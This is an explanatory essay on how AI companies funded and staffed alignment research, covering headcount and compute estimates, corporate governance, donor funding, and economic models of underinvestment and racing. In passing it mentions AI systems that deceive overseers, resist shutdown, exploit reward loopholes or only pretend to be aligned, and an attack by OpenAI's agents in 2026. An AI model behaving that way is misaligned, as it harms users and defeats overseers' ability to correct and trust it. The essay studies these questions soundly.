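# Why AI companies funded and staffed alignment research as they did

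## Alignment research and the resources it competes for

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems have become too capable for people to check easily. Much of it takes place at frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. These companies have spent far less on it than on making their models more capable. They have also started, moved and closed alignment teams, sometimes within a year, and outsiders have often struggled to see why. Judging whether that record amounts to neglect, and what caused it, depends partly on what counts as alignment research and what a team needs to carry it out.

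The worry behind alignment research predates the companies' products. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that AI beyond human ability could turn out either very well or catastrophically, so the alignment work has to come first. Yudkowsky argues that any such system built with current methods would escape control and lead to human extinction. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, turned the worry into five engineering problems: how to stop a system from doing damage on the way to its goal, how to stop it from earning its reward through a loophole, how to supervise work that takes people too long to check, how to let a system try new things without disaster, and how to make it behave well in conditions unlike those of its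 training.

### Where alignment research ends and capability research begins

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and safety as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. A model that faithfully helps its user build a weapon is aligned with that user but not safe. Safety work therefore includes alignment research as well as misuse prevention, tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring of models in use, and content safeguards. Capability research is meant to make models able to do more.

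It is hard to tell from the name "safety team" what its members work on. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes the field as a coalition of camps. Some researchers ask only whether models do what they are supposed to do, and others worry about systems that deceive their overseers or resist shutdown. A third camp regards talk of extinction as a distraction from bias and harms to workers.

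Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can be both alignment research and capability research. People compare answers from a model and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. This aligns the model in the plain sense of moving it towards what people want from it. It also makes the model a much better product, because customers can use a model that follows instructions. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives human feedback as an example of a safety goal that also improves capabilities, and points to its use in search, advertising and recommender systems. RLHF works only as far as the people giving feedback can tell a good answer from a bad one, a limit that matters for the long-term alignment problem.

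Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer, can also improve capabilities, though less visibly. Reading a model's internal states might let a researcher catch it deceiving its users, but it might also let an engineer find and fix the cause of its failures at long calculations. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an interpretability paper, assesses its own side effects. It describes the work as mainly improving transparency and control, but lists a diffuse risk that companies and countries may race harder if people worry less about models that only pretend to be aligned.

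The totals for such projects depend on whether one sorts them by purpose or by effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* favours effect, recommending that safety researchers avoid "general capabilities externalities", meaning side effects that make models more capable across the board, and that their work improve safety by more than would have happened anyway. By that standard, a good deal of alignment work looks doubtful. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on alignment tests largely track a model's general ability and the compute used to train it, so a developer can improve them by building a bigger model. The paper also gives the standard reply, that alignment concerns how readily people can direct a system towards a goal, whatever its level of skill. Anthropic rejects the idea of a trade-off. The filing for its share sale described a culture where capability and safety "are mutually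 reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A company and its critics can disagree in good faith about whether human feedback training counts as safety spending.

### What a research team needs

Staff are the most visible resource. Many people who can do alignment research can also do capability research, so both draw on the same hires. A company may put its alignment researchers in a separate safety team, with its own head and budget, or embed them in research and product teams. Embedded staff are hard for outsiders to count. When Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gave an outside estimate of 119 safety staff at Anthropic, the company replied that this materially understated the number because safety was "not siloed into one function".

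Alignment research also competes for compute, the processor time used to train, test and run models. An alignment experiment may involve training a model many times with small changes, or running it through thousands of situations in search of one bad response. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that this search is so demanding because alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make a system do and put a bound on its worst case, while mainstream AI researchers show what a system can do and are satisfied with good average performance. For alignment researchers, a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. This puts them at a disadvantage in competing for resources, since a long search that finds no failures uses a lot of processor time and leaves them little to demonstrate.

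An alignment team also needs access to its company's unreleased models. Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and that a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. University researchers can't build such models themselves. Only people inside the companies, or outsiders they let in, can study some alignment questions, including how the newest models behave before anyone has added safeguards. When a company closes a team, it may therefore end work that no outside institute can continue.

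Finally, alignment teams need some authority over release, because without it a company can ship a model even after the team finds a fault. Most frontier developers now have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They add that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.

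Of these resources, companies ration compute most explicitly. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that the company had been short of compute for many years, that every team had people whose productivity depended directly on how much they got, and that its allocation caused the "most intense internal conversations". Processor time used for an alignment experiment can't be used to train the next model or serve customers.

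Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, described how OpenAI allocated compute, based on accounts from about half a dozen people familiar with one of its safety teams. The company reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Researchers who had a new project between budget meetings could request additional processors, known as "flex" compute. Executives decided on these requests; the vice president of research relayed refusals, and the chief technology officer was among those involved in the decisions. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment, but any company with too few processors needs a similar arrangement. Under this arrangement, reopening the budget every three months favours teams that have something new to show each time. Teams also depend on a senior advocate with what Kahn's sources called "political capital".

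### Who controls the budget

The executives who divide the compute answer to someone, and the legal form of the company determines to whom.

In the most ordinary arrangement, the laboratory is a division of a listed company. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, and Meta's AI laboratories belong to Meta. The parent's executives set the laboratory's budget, and they answer to a board that shareholders elect. A division can have a strong research culture and a leader who cares about safety, but it has no separate owners to appeal to if the parent's priorities change.

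OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. In 2019 it created a capped-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. Any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The cap was meant to let investors earn a great deal while removing the reason to chase unlimited returns.

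In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares when the change took effect. It appoints all of the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. This gives the foundation firm control on paper, but Transformer points out that the two boards were virtually identical. The directors were therefore largely supervising themselves, with the exception of Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

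A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that an ordinary company's directors could not turn down such a high offer without breaching their duty to shareholders, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed more than the price. But a public benefit corporation has wide leeway in deciding how to measure the benefit, and its legal form does not require it to spend a set amount on anything.

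Two public benefit corporations can therefore differ a lot in practice. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware go beyond balancing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, stresses that directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. It is not obvious that a quarterly compute budget counts as such a decision. At Anthropic, the protection comes from who holds the votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that an independent trust elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that this might lead to decisions against their financial interests. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026,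 according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, relies on investors who are willing to wait. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts its reported funding at $8 billion and quotes its statement that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". No product team competes with its researchers for processors, but capability research and alignment research still compete with each other for them within a single project.

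### What "underfunded" can mean

People who call alignment research underfunded may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

People who say alignment research was under-resourced may mean that a team got less than its company promised. Checking this requires a specific promise and a record of what the team received, and both can be missing. In the best-known case, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to one team in 2023, but one of Kahn's sources said the company had never set clear metrics for calculating the amount. Allocation records are internal, so outsiders depend on staff who are willing to talk. A broken promise is evidence about a company's reliability, but it doesn't show how many resources the work needed.

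People who call alignment research underfunded may mean that it gets little compared with capability research. Checking this requires totals for both, counted by the same rules, which again raises the question of how to count human feedback training. Headcounts are the usual substitute. The estimate in Mint, 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four companies, came from a firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Three of the companies called it too low but gave no figures of their own. Compute is even harder to compare. Epoch AI, a research organisation, could estimate what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5 from the size of the computer cluster, the length of the run and the price of processor time, but this method can't show how a company divided the rest of its compute among its teams. Even a lopsided ratio proves little by itself, just as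 car makers spending less on crash tests than on building cars doesn't show that the tests are inadequate.

The most serious claim is that companies spend less on alignment research than the risk warrants. Supporting it would require estimates of how much harm misaligned systems might do and how far additional research would reduce that harm. Neither estimate exists in a form that most experts accept. Bengio and colleagues observe that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. That leaves partial evidence, such as promising projects that stalled for lack of processors, incidents that earlier work might have prevented, and companies' own warnings. Anthropic has said that its technology could one day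 kill up to 8 billion people, and a company that believes this has, on its own view of the risk, a high standard to meet. Even then, the case for more spending would depend on showing that it would improve safety.

### Candidate explanations

Five explanations for the companies' choices recur, and each leads one to expect something different in the record.

- Incentives. Much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on people outside the company, which economists call an externality, and a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. If this is the main cause, safety work that also improves the product should do well, work without a commercial use should go short, and budgets should tighten as competition does.
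- Foresight. Executives may not have expected models to improve so fast, or may have thought that useful alignment research had to wait for more capable models to study. Resources should then arrive in jumps, after a surprise.
- A shortage of researchers or of tractable problems. Perhaps companies spent about as much as they could spend well. Unfilled posts and unused budgets would support this explanation, and refused requests for compute would count against it.
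- Internal politics. A team may gain or lose resources because of who leads it and whom that person has sided with. One would look for changes that follow a departure or a boardroom dispute, with no new evidence about risk in between.
- Government policy. Laws, contracts and official pressure may have required some kinds of safety work, rewarded others or made them a liability. Spending should then cluster on what officials ask for and move when they change their minds, though with a lag, since major legislation typically takes years and models improve month by month.

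Several of these explanations may apply at one company at the same time, and a single event often fits more than one. An executive who refuses a safety team's request for compute may be protecting a product launch, acting on a grudge, or doubting that the project will work. Timing and comparison with other teams help to distinguish these reasons. If other long-term research groups lost compute in the same quarter, a general shortage is a more likely cause than a quarrel with the safety team.

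## What is known about spending on safety

Yearly figures for each company's spending on alignment research would help test these explanations. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic declined to tell a journalist even how many people they employ on safety. Outsiders have therefore counted what they can see, mostly job titles, publications and financial reports. They define safety differently, and most count all safety work because alignment research is hard to distinguish from outside.

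### Staff

After the companies turned down her request for safety headcounts, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to make its own count. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the firm had found 373 safety staff, about 3.4% of the workforce at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

Mint's version of the column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, 119, which leaves 254 for the other three companies combined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all objected to the count. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

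The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai deliberately counted broadly, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people may do little safety work or may not be employees. But Glass.ai worked from public sources, so it would have missed safety researchers who have no online profile or whose profile doesn't mention safety. Without the companies' own records, nobody can tell which error is larger.

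*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) uses a narrower definition, counting only technical safety researchers, in full-time equivalents. It lists 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, out of 604 in the whole field. Glass.ai's figure for those two companies plus xAI is more than five times as high. Hiring between the two counts may explain part of the gap, but the difference in definitions probably explains most of it.

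The total of 11,000 employees is also a poor basis for comparing safety with capability research, because it includes sales staff, lawyers and accountants. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the companies' vacancies in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research of every kind made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Vacancies are weak evidence about existing staff, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Still, hiring salespeople lowers the share of staff who work on safety, even if the number of safety researchers stays the same. If, say, a quarter of the 11,000 did research and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety staff would make up about 14% of researchers.

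A small team can still solve a major problem. Olson notes that a core group of roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that won DeepMind's Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize, though she presents this as an example of publicity out of proportion to effort.

Advertised salaries give a rough estimate of the researchers' pay. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised a job researching biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). At those rates, the 373 people would cost their employers between $110 million and $166 million a year in base salary. That excludes the shares that AI companies give their staff, which can be worth more than the salary, and the compute that the researchers use.

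### Publications

Outsiders can count a company's publications without its help. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. One of Google's Gemini language models estimated from each title how likely the piece was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a piece as safety research if its safety probability was above one half, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the safety share changed over time.

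The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke had expected the reverse from the companies' reputations, and concluded that Anthropic's standing as the safety company rests mostly on its output around 2023. But the samples are small, and the margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap.

Readers who commented on a second copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* identified several problems worse than sample size. Anthropic puts much of its alignment work on a separate website that Finke's program did not search, so some of the apparent decline may come from a change in where Anthropic posts its work. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science unrelated to its general-purpose models, which makes its safety share look low.

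The most damaging objection to measuring safety research by publications is that this leaves out the research companies keep private. Frontier developers rarely publish work that would help a rival build a better model, but they still publish a good deal of safety work. Safety therefore probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research. OpenAI's share could have risen because the company did more safety research or because it published less of everything else.

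Finke's own main reservation is that every item counts equally, so a short post by two people counts as much as a year's work by fifty. Finke suggests using research papers instead and weighting them by number of authors.

Conference papers are more alike than blog posts, and there are far more of them. The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026. A language model was used to classify every paper by its title and abstract, and 2,328 papers (4.2%) were classed as safety research.

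| Conference year | Safety research as a share of all papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

Here too, safety research is hard to separate from other work, especially research on truthfulness or on explaining a model's answers. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Only nine papers concern AI control, the study of how to prevent an untrusted model from causing damage.

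The 8.3% is a share of papers and Glass.ai's 3.4% is a share of employees, so comparing them can't show whether companies lag behind universities. But the table is relevant to whether companies ran short of researchers to hire. About ten times as many new safety papers came out in 2026 as in 2023, which gave companies a larger pool of researchers to choose from. Most of these people were new to the field's established institutions. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers with an available text did. Many of the newcomers have probably never worked with a frontier model, so the number of people ready to lead a company's alignment project may have grown much more slowly.

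### What the companies' finances show

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese figures come from the detailed accounts that both companies had to publish when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because Epoch worked them out from press reports of the company's own projections.

By this estimate, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025. Compute for research and development, including training new models, accounted for $4.1 billion, and compute for serving customers accounted for $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion went to staff and everything else. Research compute made up 42% of Anthropic's spending, compared with 45% of MiniMax's in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half of the year.

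Epoch does not list safety as a separate category for any of the three companies, and its costs are spread across the other categories. Interpretability experiments use research compute, as do training runs for the next model. Filters that check customers' requests for dangerous content add to the cost of serving customers, and safety researchers' pay is counted under staff.

Headcounts also leave out compute, which made up about 70% of Anthropic's estimated spending, so two safety teams of the same size could differ greatly in what they cost and what they could attempt. The best-known public number for alignment compute, OpenAI's 20% pledge of 2023, doesn't show how much was actually spent.

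Compute budgets have since grown so fast that safety spending can rise and still shrink relative to them. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A safety budget that doubled over the same period would have fallen by almost half relative to those costs.

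### How the definition changes the answer

A worked example shows how much depends on what one counts. Take a company with the costs that Epoch estimates for Anthropic in 2025 and the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found there. The remaining inputs are invented for illustration:

- Each member of the safety staff costs $1 million a year, including shares and overheads. Sixty do alignment research, and 59 work on testing and misuse prevention.
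- Alignment experiments use 2% of research compute, and tests for dangerous abilities use 1%.
- Monitoring, in which a second model checks what the first one is doing, uses 3% of the compute for serving customers.
- Human feedback training uses 10% of research compute.

Alignment research then costs $60 million for staff and $82 million for compute, or $142 million in all. Readers can add the other items one at a time.

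| What counts as safety | Added cost | Total | Share of $9.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | $142 million | $142 million | 1.5% |
| With testing and misuse prevention | $100 million | $242 million | 2.5% |
| With monitoring | $81 million | $323 million | 3.3% |
| With human feedback training | $410 million | $733 million | 7.6% |

The share in the last row (7.6%) is about five times the share in the first (1.5%), though the company's activities are the same in every row. A critic could quote the lower figure and the company the higher one, and both figures would be correctly calculated.

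The estimate depends most on how much compute human feedback training used. If it used 5% of research compute instead of 10%, the final share would be 5.4%, and if it used 20%, the share would be 11.8%. The number of staff matters less. If Anthropic is right about the headcount and the true figure is twice what Glass.ai found, the share for alignment research alone would rise from 1.5% to 2.1%, and the broadest share from 7.6% to 8.8%.

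A company can truthfully report that its safety spending has risen without giving its alignment researchers any more money, for example if it added monitoring after an accident.

### Money from governments and donors

Funders outside the companies usually announce their grants, so their spending is better documented. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million, in July 2025. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 awards and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. The projects are in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from DSIT, the institute's parent department.

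OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the other backers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said it would have no influence over which projects the fund chose. It justified the contribution by arguing that companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs large models and a lot of compute, while independent teams can try ideas that fit no company's plans. Some of those ideas might still be useful if today's main methods fail on more capable systems.

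These are small sums for the companies. OpenAI's contribution would pay the base salaries of 17 to 25 researchers for a year at the rates it advertised. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several developers, runs a similar fund, which gave a little over $5 million to 11 recipients in one round, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Philanthropists have given far more. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts donations to the whole field at around $9 million in 2017. The largest funder today is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. The organisation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is at least twice what the safety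 staff in Glass.ai's count would earn in base salary at OpenAI's advertised rates, but less than a tenth of what Epoch estimates Anthropic spent on research compute that year.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 under Geoffrey Irving. The grant was announced in July (Pirate Wires, 2026). In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it wants to bring rigorous alignment research closer to an even footing with the frontier developers. Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. The money will pay for researchers, AI systems that help with mathematical proofs, and small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution says it can't match the shares that frontier developers offer their staff. It also rules out large training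 runs, so the grant won't give it a frontier model to study before release, as a company's own alignment team has.

The terms of the grant fit Coefficient Giving's view that people are now scarcer than money. Coefficient says that its own staff time is the main limit on its work and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. It hopes that some employees of frontier developers will leave to start new organisations. This is some evidence that a shortage of researchers held back spending, despite the growth in conference papers, though the shortage seems to be worst among people experienced enough to run a project. But it dates from 2026, after a rapid increase in funding, so it is weak evidence about whether the companies had trouble finding such people in 2020 or 2023.

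Much of the future funding that donors expect depends on the value of AI companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicts that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a projection from a model and that nobody has committed the money. 80,000 Hours cites another estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation. Both figures cover giving to all causes, and alignment research might get a small part of it.

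Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are not binding, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the value of a single company. If a serious accident caused AI shares to crash, donors would have less to give just when people most wanted more safety research.

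Stan also sees a problem for outside scrutiny. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026, relies on funding from Coefficient. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, ahead of the expected wave of new donations. Future donors who hold most of their wealth in Anthropic or OpenAI shares would have a financial reason to prefer research the companies can use over research that might delay a release.

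## Why companies might spend too little or start too late

Candidate explanations for low spending include companies' incentives, limited foresight, and a shortage of researchers or tractable problems. These three lead to different predictions about when companies would spend more, and on what. The incentive explanation has the most theory behind it.

### When a company bears only part of the harm

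Bengio and colleagues write that private companies have the least reason to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. If a model produces fake sexual images of a real person, the harm falls on that person and does not itself cost the developer money. A court may not make the developer pay for it either, because the developer, the firm that built an application on the model and the user may all have contributed.

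A simple model shows how much this can matter. A company spends x on safety. The chance of a serious accident starts at p₀ and falls to p₀e^(−kx), where k measures how well the spending works. The accident does total harm H, and the company bears a share θ of it through damages, lost business and a lower share price. The company chooses x to minimise its own expected cost:

x + θHp₀e^(−kx)

One more dollar of safety saves the company kθHp₀e^(−kx) in expected losses. It pays to keep spending until that saving falls to one dollar, which happens at

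x = ln(kθHp₀) / k

A planner who counted everyone's losses would set θ to 1 and spend ln(kHp₀)/k. The company therefore spends ln(1/θ)/k less than the planner would. As long as the company spends anything, this gap depends only on its share of the harm and on how well the spending works.

Some invented numbers illustrate the result. Let p₀ be 10%, H be $1,000 billion, θ be 10% and k be 0.5 per billion dollars, so that each billion cuts the remaining risk by 39%.

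| Who decides | Safety spending | Remaining chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Planner who counts all the harm | $7.8 billion | 0.2% |
| Company that bears 10% of the harm | $3.2 billion | 2% |
| The same company, if safety work also costs it sales | $1.8 billion | 4% |
| Company that bears 2% of the harm or less | Nothing | 10% |

The planner's extra $4.6 billion would prevent $18 billion of expected harm. Only $1.8 billion of that harm would have fallen on the company, so the company would spend more than it saved.

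The third row adds a cost of delay. If each billion dollars of safety work delays a release long enough to lose the company another billion in profit, safety costs the company twice as much, and the company spends ln(kθHp₀/2)/k, or $1.8 billion. If each billion of safety work lost it $4 billion in profit, it would spend nothing. If customers buy from a rival during the delay, society loses little, and $7.8 billion is still the right amount for the planner to spend. If they go without, they lose out too, and the planner's figure falls to $6.4 billion.

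For a catastrophe, θ is likely to be small, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Lawyers call a firm that could never pay for the damage it might do "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this first among the reasons firms take too little care. If the company in the example is worth $100 billion, it already stands to lose everything. If the harm were ten times larger, at $10,000 billion, the planner would spend $12.4 billion, but the company would still spend $3.2 billion.

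Underestimating a risk can reduce a company's spending as much as not bearing it. A company that expected to bear all the harm, but put the chance of an accident at 1% instead of 10%, would also spend $3.2 billion. So we can't tell from a low budget whether executives disregarded a risk to other people or underestimated it. Trout finds overconfidence common in young industries full of venture-backed start-ups, which makes honest underestimation plausible.

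The result doesn't depend on the exponential curve, which is used for convenience. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) assumes that the accident rate falls as a power of the amount of safety training data, a pattern that machine-learning researchers have found for other kinds of error. With an exponent of 1, a company that bore a tenth of the harm would spend 32% of the planner's amount, compared with 41% in the example above.

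### Racing against other developers

So far, rivals have mattered only because a company could lose sales to them. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled what happens when several teams race to build a powerful AI system first. In their model, as described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team chooses its level of safety once, and a lower level improves its chance of winning. If the winner's system causes a disaster, every team gets zero. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much a team loses by not winning. When e = 0, losers get as much as the winner, so no team has a reason to cut safety. When e = 1, a loser gets nothing even if there is no disaster.

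A version with two teams shows why the size of the lead matters. Each team's score is its technical capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. The safety level runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance of avoiding a disaster. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The follower could win by choosing a level slightly below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Losing would be worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore accepts losing only if s is at most Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without inviting a challenge. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the follower halves the gap, the chance of disaster rises to 80%, even though neither team's view of the danger has changed.

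*Racing to the Precipice* is a theoretical paper, and there is little evidence on how people behave in an AI race. The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is in its title, and it fits the idea that a competitor faces more pressure to compromise on safety as it loses ground.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a disaster that would hurt AI developers themselves need not stop them from racing. If a catastrophe would hurt a developer just as badly when a rival caused it, the developer faces the same loss whether it deploys now or waits, so the loss does not affect its choice. Developers then race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The argument depends on each developer believing that its own restraint would hardly change the total danger.

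Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops that assumption. In the paper's model, three companies each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three, but each company counts only the third of the hazard it adds that falls on itself. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's final value. Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets one research share for all three companies to maximise their joint value.

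| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Companies choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan calculates how much a month's delay must lower cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, before a company will accept it. Companies under a common rule would accept a reduction of 0.0025, while a racing company would want 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that 0.083, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience for profits, 0.005 from ignoring the hazard to the other companies, and 0.075 from the prize.

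The share of the problem attributed to the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule. If the companies first start to count all the hazard they add, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, because a company that counts a third of the hazard gives three times the weight to any private gain from speed.

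Restraint by one company achieves little in this model. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it applied to all three. This supports a reason safety-minded executives often give for keeping pace with rivals. It also shows why they might prefer a joint agreement, although such an agreement can conflict with antitrust law.

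Raising safety budgets helps less than one might expect. The companies in the table spend 5% of their compute on safety. If a rule made them spend 25%, they would put the other 75% into capability research, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same safety budget and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4%. A company could therefore increase its safety spending every year and still lose part of the benefit because it is racing its rivals.

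These figures describe a scenario, with the 18 months and the 75% taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research and then chose the pull of the prize to produce that result, so the model isn't evidence that real companies race this hard. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule still helps, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about a 12% chance, no prize in the model makes companies settle on the assumed speed. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though Gan notes that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate.

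### Safety that customers reward

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how competition can both discourage and encourage investment in safety. Firms in highly competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, serving another customer is cheap, and a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The market for general-purpose AI has all these features. But releasing a risky model can damage a company's reputation and drive users away. The report adds that direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking, so the case for underinvestment rested on theory and evidence from other industries.

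In the earlier example, suppose that an accident would cost the company $100 billion in lost customers, on top of the $100 billion it already stands to lose. The company would then spend $4.6 billion on safety instead of $3.2 billion. This assumes that it survives the accident and still has customers to lose.

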